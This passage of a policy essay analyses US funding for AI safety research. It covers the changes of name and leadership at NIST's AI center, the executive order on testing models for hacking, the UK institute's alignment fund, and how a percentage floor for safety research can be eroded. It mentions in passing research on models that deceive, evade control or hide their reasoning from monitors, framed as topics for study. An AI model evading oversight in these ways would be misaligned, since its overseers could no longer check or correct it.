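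The figure was the same two years later, when the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The explanatory statement for 2026, as quoted by the appropriations tracker Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, but only "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. NIST could therefore follow both instructions by giving CAISI $2 million and spending $53 million on its other AI work. Neither instruction appears to be legally binding.

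A budget presentation by NIST (2026) shows that funding for its laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million in 2026. Federal Budget IQ reports that the agency's main research account rose by $392 million that year, to about $1.2 billion, but it grew only because Congress added $405.3 million for outside projects that its members had chosen. NIST planned to protect a few priorities from the laboratory cut, including cybersecurity and measurements for emerging technologies, and to spread the reduction across the rest.

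CAISI's allocation lost some value to inflation, but none of it went to another program, so displacement does not explain what happened to CAISI. It is also hard to tell from the budget whether CAISI's mission drifted, because Congress did not divide its $10 million among research, evaluation and standards. NIST could have moved all of the money from one kind of work to another without changing the total.

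### New names, tasks and directors

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it new instructions. It was to be industry's main contact in government for testing AI systems, and to evaluate national security risks, such as AI systems helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation of American companies.

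This was a smaller change than the new name suggests. In August 2024 the original institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested models from both companies, mostly for skill at biology, hacking and programming. It also set up a task force with defense, energy and security agencies in November 2024, two months before President Biden left office. Its published strategy promised to advance the science of AI safety, but on $10 million a year it never had a large research program to lose. In 2025 the new administration mainly changed the purpose of the institute's evaluations, tying them more closely to national security and competition with China.

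The bigger disruption came in 2026. Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Fall had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July, three months after taking over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become CAISI's acting director.

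In June 2026, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Until then, CAISI had published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, most recently on May 1. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open results help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe software (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

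Five months later, CAISI still wasn't publishing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, and NIST has also retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence*. The second renaming is therefore weaker evidence about the center's mission than the first.

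Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for altered findings.

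A minimum share for safety research would not have prevented any of this. Commerce could have replaced the directors and the White House could have stopped the reports even if the center had spent every protected dollar on research. The 5 percent rule did not protect the genome institute's ethics advisers either.

### Who tests new models

When the administration decided to test powerful models before their release, President Trump gave the leading role to security agencies rather than to the center. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of developing a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They were also to design a voluntary framework under which companies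 could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI. The head of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, after consulting several officials listed in the order, none of them from Commerce. The order covers hacking in detail, but it does not direct any agency to study why models deceive their users or evade oversight.

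The timing helps explain the emphasis. The White House finalized the framework on August 3, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. An administration facing an attack wants to know what the next model can do, and a grant that might produce a better oversight method in three years does not meet that need. Any president would face this pressure, which resembles the pressure on the FAA to favor research it can use soon.

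Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the framework's testing CAISSI does, because the White House did not disclose the framework or how it would score the models (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unreleased in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If CAISSI does contribute, its staff may spend much of their time on secret tests for other agencies, and nobody outside the government could check how much.

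NIST still does some evaluation work publicly. In July it introduced a platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use its own data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). These grades can help buyers judge how well a model works, but a model can score very well and still behave dangerously.

### Whether security work is safety work

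Many people in the field would say that security testing is safety work, so this history is not mission drift. They have a good case, because safety research includes measuring misuse, and a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers is misusing it. In the letter, Budd treats publishing a model's security flaws as a way to protect its users, which is a reasonable description of safety work.

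The dangers also overlap. A June 2026 House bill defines catastrophic risk to include a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. A model would probably need some of the same skills for both, so a team that measures how well a model can hack also learns something about how hard that model would be to contain.

Still, a test of hacking skill shows what a model can do when asked, but not whether it would do it unasked or how to train a model that wouldn't. Most such results also lose their value when the company releases its next model. Research on methods lasts longer because a reliable way to detect deception, for example, could be used on models that do not exist yet.

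Secrecy makes the difference larger. When CAISI published its evaluation of a DeepSeek model, outside researchers could criticize the methods and improve on them. If the NSA classifies a similar test, the government learns about one model, but other researchers gain nothing unless the NSA shares the results. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report on how a model attacked a power grid would help attackers. That justifies withholding particular results, but the administration appears to have stopped the center's public reports altogether.

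The four kinds of work can be separated roughly by what they produce:

| Kind of work | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | A method or finding that applies to future models | A way to detect deception |
| Evaluation | A measurement of a particular model | CAISI's reports on DeepSeek |
| Standards | Agreed procedures for others to follow | Guidelines for testing AI systems |
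| Security work for other agencies | Information or tools for a particular user | Classified tests of hacking skill |

Some projects belong in two rows. A team that invents a new test and then applies it to a model has done both research and evaluation. Still, the effect of a floor depends on which rows count as safety research. If every row counts, CAISSI could report that it spends nearly its whole budget on safety research, and a floor would change nothing. If only the first row counts, the center might fall far short of the floor. The government's figures for nanotechnology risk research had the same problem.

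### How the British institute kept its research

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a task force in 2023, which the government had set up earlier that year with £100 million. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. On paper, these changes look much like those made in Washington four months later.

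The institute continued its research, though. The agenda it published in May 2025 covers cyberattacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, and crime, but it also includes research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and control (keeping a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong). In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with help from companies and foundations, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries.

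The institute also still publishes research on these risks. *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which makes it harder for people to check what the models are doing. This is research on oversight in general, and the institute published it while the American center was publishing nothing.

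Money is the simplest explanation for the difference, because a larger budget lets officials meet urgent demands without giving up slower work. The British institute has put its funding at £66 million a year. The Associated Press puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $10 million against $80 million. If testing new models for security agencies cost $8 million a year in either country, the American center would have $2 million left for everything else, and the British institute would have $72 million.

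A large budget makes research possible, but people still have to choose to do it. The institute recruited senior people from AI companies and universities who cared about alignment, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the subject at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute also had support from ministers in both a Conservative government, which created it, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024, which kept it and gave it more to do. By contrast, the new American administration came into office saying it disliked its predecessor's approach to AI safety.

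The Alignment Project's outside partners may have added some protection. Companies, foundations and other governments joined to support alignment research, so British ministers could not easily move that money to crime prevention without losing them. This works something like a small private floor, though it lasts only as long as the grants. Partners that sell AI also have their own interests in what the fund studies.

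The British institute's new name may even have helped protect its research. Ministers who wanted to talk about economic growth and national security could defend a security institute more easily than a safety institute, and loss of control over AI systems is plausibly a security risk. If so, this was relabelling in reverse, with officials using a fashionable label to protect existing work.

The British case shows that safety research can continue after a change of name and an increase in security work. It does not yet prove that such research can do without a floor. The institute has operated for only three years, and ministers can reverse the decisions its research depends on. Alignment's share of the annual budget also can't be calculated from the £27 million, which covers several years and includes partners' money. That share could have fallen since 2023 even as the amount rose.

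### What NSF spends on AI safety

Most federal support for university research on AI comes from NSF and the defense agencies, not from CAISSI. NSF's clearest commitment to safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program it opened in 2023 with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The program offered up to $20 million over two years for research on AI systems whose safety could be established with high confidence, even in situations their designers had not foreseen. In October 2023, NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million.

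NSF said at the time that it invested more than $700 million a year in AI, so the first round of $10.9 million equaled at most 1.6 percent of a year's spending. That is a poor estimate of safety's share. It could be too low because it leaves out related work that NSF pays for through other programs, on topics such as cybersecurity and the reliability of robots. But it also includes some money from the charity and compares grants that last several years with a single year's spending, which makes the share look larger.

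No better official figure seems to exist, because agencies have no shared category for safety research. For example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on making AI systems harder to deceive, which it labeled robustness. Analysts might count that work as either safety research or military security, and their choice would change the federal total by millions of dollars.

NSF's public description of its goals would not stop a program officer from cutting safety research either. On its page about AI, now called *Super Intelligence*, NSF summarizes its investments as a way to make discoveries, bring them to American businesses and train workers, in order to "drive U.S. global leadership and economic competitiveness." The summary does not mention safety. This does not show that NSF has stopped funding safety research, since a summary of aims is weak evidence of what reviewers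 choose.

Publication counts give a rough idea of the field's size. *The State of Global AI Safety Research* (2024), from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. The estimate covers the whole world and includes research paid for by companies, so it does not measure the federal share. It also relies on a computer to classify papers, and it counts a paper on a theorem the same as one on a million-dollar experiment.

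NSF publishes an abstract and a dollar amount for each award, so someone could get a better estimate by rating its AI awards as Maynard rated nanotechnology projects. Until someone does, a legislator who proposes a 10 percent floor cannot know whether it would double NSF's safety research or only match what NSF already funds.

### Bills for a federal AI body

Because the Commerce Department created the center on its own authority, it could rename the center and change its tasks without asking Congress. Several members of Congress want to give the center a charter in law. The House science committee approved one such bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on June 25, 2026 (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). A charter would make the center harder to abolish, as Widder argues a charter did for TIP. But it would protect safety research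 only if it described and provided for that research.

Three longer proposals from 2026 show how little protection Congress has considered. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the *American Leadership in AI Act*. In the Senate, Young and Cantwell introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. The table compares the sections that would establish the center.

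| | Obernolte and Trahan | Lieu | Young and Cantwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized funding | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | $10 million for 2027 | No amount |
| Research on AI risks | One of 27 duties | Required | No separate duty among 17 functions |
| Minimum share for safety research | None | None | None |
| Expires after | Three years | Six years | No date |

The technology directorate bill that Young sponsored in 2020 had five minimum percentages, but his section on the AI center has none. It gives the center the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI systems. The center's functions include testing methods and safeguards against weapons development, both useful for safety. They also include listing occupations that need training, studying the supply chain for computer chips and finding ways to use AI against fraud.

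Lieu's bill has the strongest wording. Most of the center's activities would be optional, but it "shall" support research that assesses and reduces the risks of AI systems "across several timescales." The bill would also require a confidential and anonymous way to report violations of scientific integrity, which could help if officials tried to change a finding. But the research requirement covers reliability and security as well as safety, and it specifies no funding amount, so a single small grant for computer security research might satisfy it. The $10 million the bill authorizes would only match the center's existing funding.

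The Obernolte and Trahan draft offers ten times as much. It also defines interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, in detail and specifically includes deceptive behavior. But the clearest assignment of research on risk is the 25th of its 27 duties, which covers studies of AI's "capabilities, risks, and assessment," and the center could carry out that duty by studying capabilities alone.

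The draft would also require the center to pay for a large amount of regulatory work from the same $100 million. The center would license private auditors of AI companies, set rules on the auditors' conflicts of interest and review their findings. Within 180 days it would have to create a system for reporting serious safety incidents, and it would have to review every report from developers. The draft sets no deadline for research, so if money or staff ran short, a sensible director with no hostility to research would postpone it and do the work with deadlines first.

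The center is likely to be short of money. If Congress funded it as it funded TIP in 2026, at 24 percent of the authorized level, it would get $24 million. The draft would let the center charge fees to auditors and large AI developers and spend the money without an appropriation, which would give it some protection from Congress and help pay for the regulatory work. Fees could also cover research, since that is one of the center's duties. However, they could not exceed the center's costs, and the companies paying them would probably object to funding research on their competitors' models or on problems with no immediate solution.

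Other bills focus on regulating or testing models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program for advanced AI at the Energy Department. In July 2026, Obernolte and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. It would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These rules could make companies do more safety work at their own expense, and may do more for safety than a modest federal grant program. But auditors need reliable methods for judging a model, and none of the three charters would guarantee any money for the kind of research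 that develops them, let alone the one-third share that some AI scientists have proposed.

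## A safety floor at a new AI agency, tested with numbers

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known proposal for guaranteeing AI safety research a share of funding. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to provide at least one-third. At a hypothetical agency with a $400 million budget, a slightly lower floor of 30 percent would come to $120 million a year. But a budget cut, a narrower base and some relabelling could reduce this to $40.5 million while the agency still reported full compliance.

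### The one-third proposal and later versions

The call was released a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, according to Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023), and *Science* published the paper in May 2024. The researchers estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and they wanted safety funding to be "comparable" to funding for making AI more capable. They did not estimate what the research would cost, so the one-third figure reflects a priority, much like the 10 percent proposed for nanotechnology risks.

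They also didn't specify which spending the floor would be a share of. In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A one-third floor would set aside about $1.7 billion of that for safety if it counts as AI research money, but nothing if it counts as money for physics or medicine that pays for AI tools.

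Comparisons with other industries do not establish the right share either. The Centre for Future Generations, in a proposal for a European AI research body, puts safety at about 2 percent of the AI industry's research spending, compared with 50 to 90 percent in other industries. The higher range probably includes a lot of routine product testing, and the AI industry's share would also be above 2 percent if companies counted their own testing.

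*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeated the general request, calling for "accelerated investment" in safety research. More recent proposals for a fixed share mostly concern companies' computing power (compute) rather than their money. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the government make leading AI companies use at least 5 percent of their compute for published safety research, with the minimum later rising to perhaps 25 percent.

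In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged to spend 20 percent of its compute on keeping future AI systems under control. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then. As OpenAI added chips, the pledge therefore shrank as a share of the total. Gan also reports that Anthropic puts safety at about 6 percent of its research compute, an estimate based on best-effort labels for a single week. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 sets no amount.

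One objection to any fixed share is that nobody knows how well safety research will work. Gan tested how much this matters with a model of one company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its AI more powerful. A regulator must choose fixed shares before learning which of 13 sets of assumptions is true. In the ten sets where safety research did not also make AI more powerful, not knowing which set was true raised the probability of a catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points. In the other three, it raised the probability by up to 5.9 points in the main case, because a regulator who knew that safety research also made AI more powerful could have set aside more compute for it.

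These figures depend on assumed risks, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, and they describe a company's compute rather than an agency's grants. Still, they suggest that knowing whether safety work also improves performance matters more than knowing exactly how productive it is.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers a conditional rule to a permanent share. If automated AI research passed a set risk threshold, policymakers would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest activities into safety research or wider use of existing AI. This avoids fixing a percentage too early, but it doesn't guarantee safety research any resources, since they could all go to wider use. If an agency used this rule, whoever measured the risk against the threshold would also control the money.

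### Sorting six projects

Suppose the invented agency funds six projects at $20 million each, for a total of $120 million. Under a narrow definition, safety research is work that tries to prevent or detect dangerous behavior or misuse of highly capable, general-purpose AI and does not mainly make the AI more useful. Under a broad definition, it is any work that makes an AI system more reliable, more secure or better behaved.

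| Project | Narrow | Broad | What could change the narrow answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: tracing how a model reaches its answers | Yes | Yes | Explaining a single decision to a rejected loan applicant would not count |
| New tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon | Yes | Yes | Running an old test on each new model is evaluation, not research |
| Making a military image-recognition system harder to fool | No | Yes | The same work on a general-purpose model might count |
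| Content filters for a chatbot | Depends | Yes | Blocking instructions for making a virus counts, but blocking profanity does not |
| Model security: keeping thieves from copying a model | Depends | Yes | Thieves could remove a model's safeguards, but much of the work is ordinary network security |
| Training that makes a model both better behaved and more useful | No | Yes | It might count if behavior improved much more than performance |

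The agency just meets a 30 percent floor under the broad definition, but under the narrow one only $40 million to $80 million of the same grants counts, or 10 to 20 percent of its budget.

The one-third proposal is closer to the broad definition. Its list of research needs includes not only oversight and interpretability but also robustness, reducing bias, and defenses against attacks that use AI. But Bengio and colleagues had "generalist, autonomous AI systems" in mind, so they would probably not have counted the military image-recognition project. Anyone who combines their fraction with the narrow definition is asking for considerably more than they did.

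The training project is the hardest to place. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of ordinary performance tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely safety test scores followed it. MT-Bench, which grades a model's answers in conversation and which researchers used as a test of alignment, had a 79 percent correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the answer they prefer, had a 62 percent correlation. The performance tests themselves had an average correlation of only about 68 percent with one another, so these two "alignment" tests measured little beyond general ability.

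A grantee who promised to raise such a score could therefore do ordinary product improvement and call it safety research. Ren and colleagues would limit the term to work on goals that researchers can measurably separate from general progress. An agency could apply this limit by asking applicants to report how much their method improves ordinary performance.

However, a correlation across models does not show that a particular training method does nothing for safety. More capability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 might rate worse than the much older GPT-2 because it can help design weapons. The agency could not rely on any single test score to sort its grants.

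### How researchers have counted safety work

Several groups have tried to classify AI research on a large scale. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 conference papers for keywords, used a language model to check the matches, and classed 2,874 papers, or 2.8 percent, as purely about safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a narrower definition to 69,290 papers from many of the same conferences and found 2,182 about safety, or 3.1 percent. That share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025.

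The two totals are similar, but they consist largely of different papers. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety research and classified only 27 percent of them that way. Silva put another 31 percent under reliability and explanation, and 32 percent under general machine learning. If the agency met its floor with a mix of projects like the papers Roytburg and Miller counted, and every project cost the same, only about $33 million of the $120 million would go to safety research by Silva's definition.

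Silva's rules help show why the counts differ. They classify work on making a language model harder to fool as safety, but the same work on an image-recognition system as reliability. Methods that let a system learn by trial and error without harmful mistakes often count as general machine learning, although *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that uses a broad definition, found that much of the safety literature is about them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers products both before and after release and finds that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, or 12 percent, are about safety and reliability. These counts also cover different papers and years, so the definition explains only part of the difference.

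Even the narrow definition does not ensure that money goes to the dangers people usually cite when asking for a floor. Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers were mainly about deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or keeping control of a misbehaving system. If the agency divided its safety grants in the same proportion, those subjects would get about $1.5 million of the $120 million. The count probably understates this work, since it excludes preprints and company reports.

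Silva also criticizes the narrow definition. None of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and only 11 percent mentioned harm to people or social groups. Silva argues that safety researchers treat discrimination as a lesser problem because of whom it hurts. People can therefore have good reasons to want a broad definition, and an official who uses one is not necessarily evading the floor. But a single floor covering both bias and loss of control would let the agency spend all the money on one of them, so a legislator who wants to fund both would need two floors.

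No official count is likely to settle the matter soon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, includes a criterion on whether a government has set up dedicated funding for AI safety research, which a country could meet with one small program.

### From $120 million to $40.5 million

The invented agency's law requires 30 percent of its research budget to go to safety research. Congress then cuts the agency's budget by 40 percent. Officials exclude a quarter of the remaining money from the research budget because it pays for things such as computing facilities and operations. They then fill a quarter of the safety share with projects that would not meet the narrow definition.

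| Step | Calculation | Safety research, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---:|
| The original promise | 30% of $400 million | 120 |
| Congress cuts the budget by 40 percent | 30% of $240 million | 72 |
| Officials leave a quarter out of the base | 30% of $180 million | 54 |
| Officials relabel a quarter of the counted money | 75% of $54 million | 40.5 |

Safety research gets a third of the promised amount and 17 percent of the agency's actual budget. The agency still reports $54 million of safety research on a base of $180 million, which is exactly 30 percent.

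Each of these steps is plausible. The administration asked to cut NSF's budget by more than half in 2027. The base used to calculate NSF's share for states that win few grants left out about a quarter of the agency's budget, and Maynard's ratings excluded more than half of the government's listed spending on nanotechnology risks.

The budget cut accounts for $48 million of the $79.5 million lost. Some people would not call this a failure, since a percentage is meant to make safety research share in the agency's losses as well as its gains. But officials can take the other $31.5 million without a vote in Congress and without breaking the 30 percent rule as they interpret it.

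The weakened floor may still be worth having. If the agency's director would otherwise have spent 10 percent of the reduced budget on safety research, or $24 million, the floor adds $16.5 million. If the director would have spent 20 percent, it adds nothing.

### A dollar floor or a separate appropriation

The table applies the same three pressures to other designs Congress could choose. It assumes that the wording is in the law itself, because an agency can ignore report language.

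| Design | After the budget cut | After the change of base | After relabelling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original 30 percent floor | 72 | 54 | 40.5 |
| Dollar floor of $120 million | 120 | 120 | 90 |
| Separate appropriation, cut by 40 percent | 72 | 72 | 54 |
| 30 percent floor with an outside classifier | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Hold-harmless clause, if the agency keeps its applied awards open | 120 | 120 | 90 |

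All amounts are in millions of dollars.

A dollar floor isn't a percentage, so neither the budget cut nor the change of base lowers it, but it doesn't prevent relabelling. It also deepens the cuts to the agency's other programs. When the budget falls from $400 million to $240 million and $120 million is reserved, those programs drop from $280 million to $120 million, a loss of 57 percent. The floor protects a smaller share of the budget as the agency grows. If the budget doubled to $800 million, $120 million would be only 15 percent of it. Inflation would also reduce the floor's value, and after five years at 3 percent it would buy what $104 million buys today.

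The design therefore depends on appropriators repeating the amount every year and defending it against the companies and program managers who would lose money because of it. They would face the most pressure to lower it in the year of a large cut, when it matters most. If they reduced it in proportion to the cut, to $72 million, the same relabelling would leave $54 million.

A separate appropriation would give safety research its own account, which the agency could not shrink by redefining the research budget. The table assumes that appropriators cut the account by the same 40 percent as the rest of the agency. They could also spare it or cut it further, as they did with NSF's education account in 2026.

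Officials could still pay for doubtful projects from the account. Congress could limit this by naming the research areas the money must fund. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, makes a similar suggestion, that Congress and agencies such as NSF consider funding the most promising areas directly. The experts counted an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. At that rate, $5 million a year for each area, $54 million a year would cover ten areas, so even a reduced safety budget could pay for useful work if officials spent it on real safety projects.

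Named areas are harder to relabel but can go out of date quickly. Suppose Congress had reserved money for monitoring AI models by reading their written reasoning. Leading models now solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, and the agency would have to ask Congress for permission to spend the money on another method.

A separate account is also easy to see, which helps its supporters and opponents equally. It needs a few determined supporters on the appropriations committees, preferably from both parties. The government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, so an account labelled "AI safety research" might be an early target for cuts. An account for "AI security research" might last longer, but officials could more easily spend its money on ordinary cybersecurity.

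### An outside classifier and public award data

Congress could keep the 30 percent floor but have a classifier outside the agency decide which grants count. The agency would publish each award's abstract and amount, and the classifier would publish its rating, so that other researchers could challenge it. With a perfect classifier, all $54 million would be real safety research. The classifier could not restore money lost to the budget cut, and it could restore money lost to the change of base only if the law also told it to determine the base. Adding outside classification to the dollar floor would protect the full $120 million.

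Outsiders can do much of this work with public documents. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) sorts federal announcements of AI funding into categories and finds 124 that offered money for research on AI and 60 that offered it for creating or using AI tools. Anyone classifying an agency's spending would also want award data, because announcements show what the agency asked for but not what it funded.

A real classifier would make mistakes, though. Silva had two AI models judge whether safety or ethics was at least an equal goal of each paper. They agreed 85 percent of the time, but so many papers passed that much of this agreement could have been chance. If reviewers disagreed about 15 percent of a $54 million program, the classification of about $8 million would be in doubt.

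Grant applications would also be harder to classify than published papers, because Silva's labels didn't affect anyone's funding. Once a floor exists, applicants will learn which words get a proposal counted toward it. The classifier would have to read full proposals and check some finished projects, which takes time and money. As with AIDS research at NIH, a strict definition might exclude exploratory work.

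For companies, the AI Futures Project suggests checking whether research is published rather than whether its purpose is safety. It expects most research to mix safety with capability, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. If a company had to publish everything it did with its safety compute, its competitors would share the benefit of any capability research it funded, which would give it a reason to do real safety work. The project would start the floor at 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

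The same rule would work less well at an agency. A body with a mandate to help industry loses nothing when companies use its results, and may count that as a success. Publication would help outsiders inspect the grants, but it would not discourage officials from funding product research with safety money. Secret projects would also need separate treatment, and Congress could exclude them from the count or have them rated by an auditor with a security clearance.

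The main political condition is that whoever classifies research as safety work be independent. The White House could ask a classifier inside the new agency to report to it informally, as it did with the existing AI center's staff. GAO or the National Academies would be safer choices. The classifier should also be independent of the field, because many of the people best qualified to recognize safety research will want grants from the same fund.

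### A halt on applied awards

Under a hold-harmless clause, the agency could not make new applied awards in any year when safety research received less than $120 million. A fixed amount avoids the weakness of the 2021 Senate clause, which compared funding only with the previous year. Like the dollar floor, the clause does not depend on a base. But it reserves no money for safety research, and the agency could choose to stop making new applied awards rather than fund safety research at that level.

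Suppose the agency owes $100 million this year on applied grants it has already made. If it divides the $240 million in the old proportions, safety research gets $72 million and applied work gets $168 million, but $68 million of the applied money is unusable because new awards have stopped. To lift the halt, the agency would have to move $48 million to safety research, leaving only $20 million for new applied awards. A director might decide that lifting the halt was not worth the trouble.

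Officials would be more tempted to relabel projects. If they reclassified $48 million of applied projects as safety research, they could meet the $120 million requirement and lift the halt without changing any of the work. The clause therefore needs someone outside the agency to classify projects more than the other designs do. It also gives the agency the least flexibility, because a cut by Congress can trigger the halt too.

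The clause would help politically because companies hoping for applied awards would have a reason to lobby for safety funding. But they might find it easier to lobby for a waiver, so the clause would last only if its supporters could refuse a waiver when a popular program stopped.

If Congress based the test on money awarded, the clause would also penalize an agency that left its safety money unspent. This would deter officials who want to keep making applied awards, but an administration that wanted to shrink the whole agency might welcome a halt to those awards.
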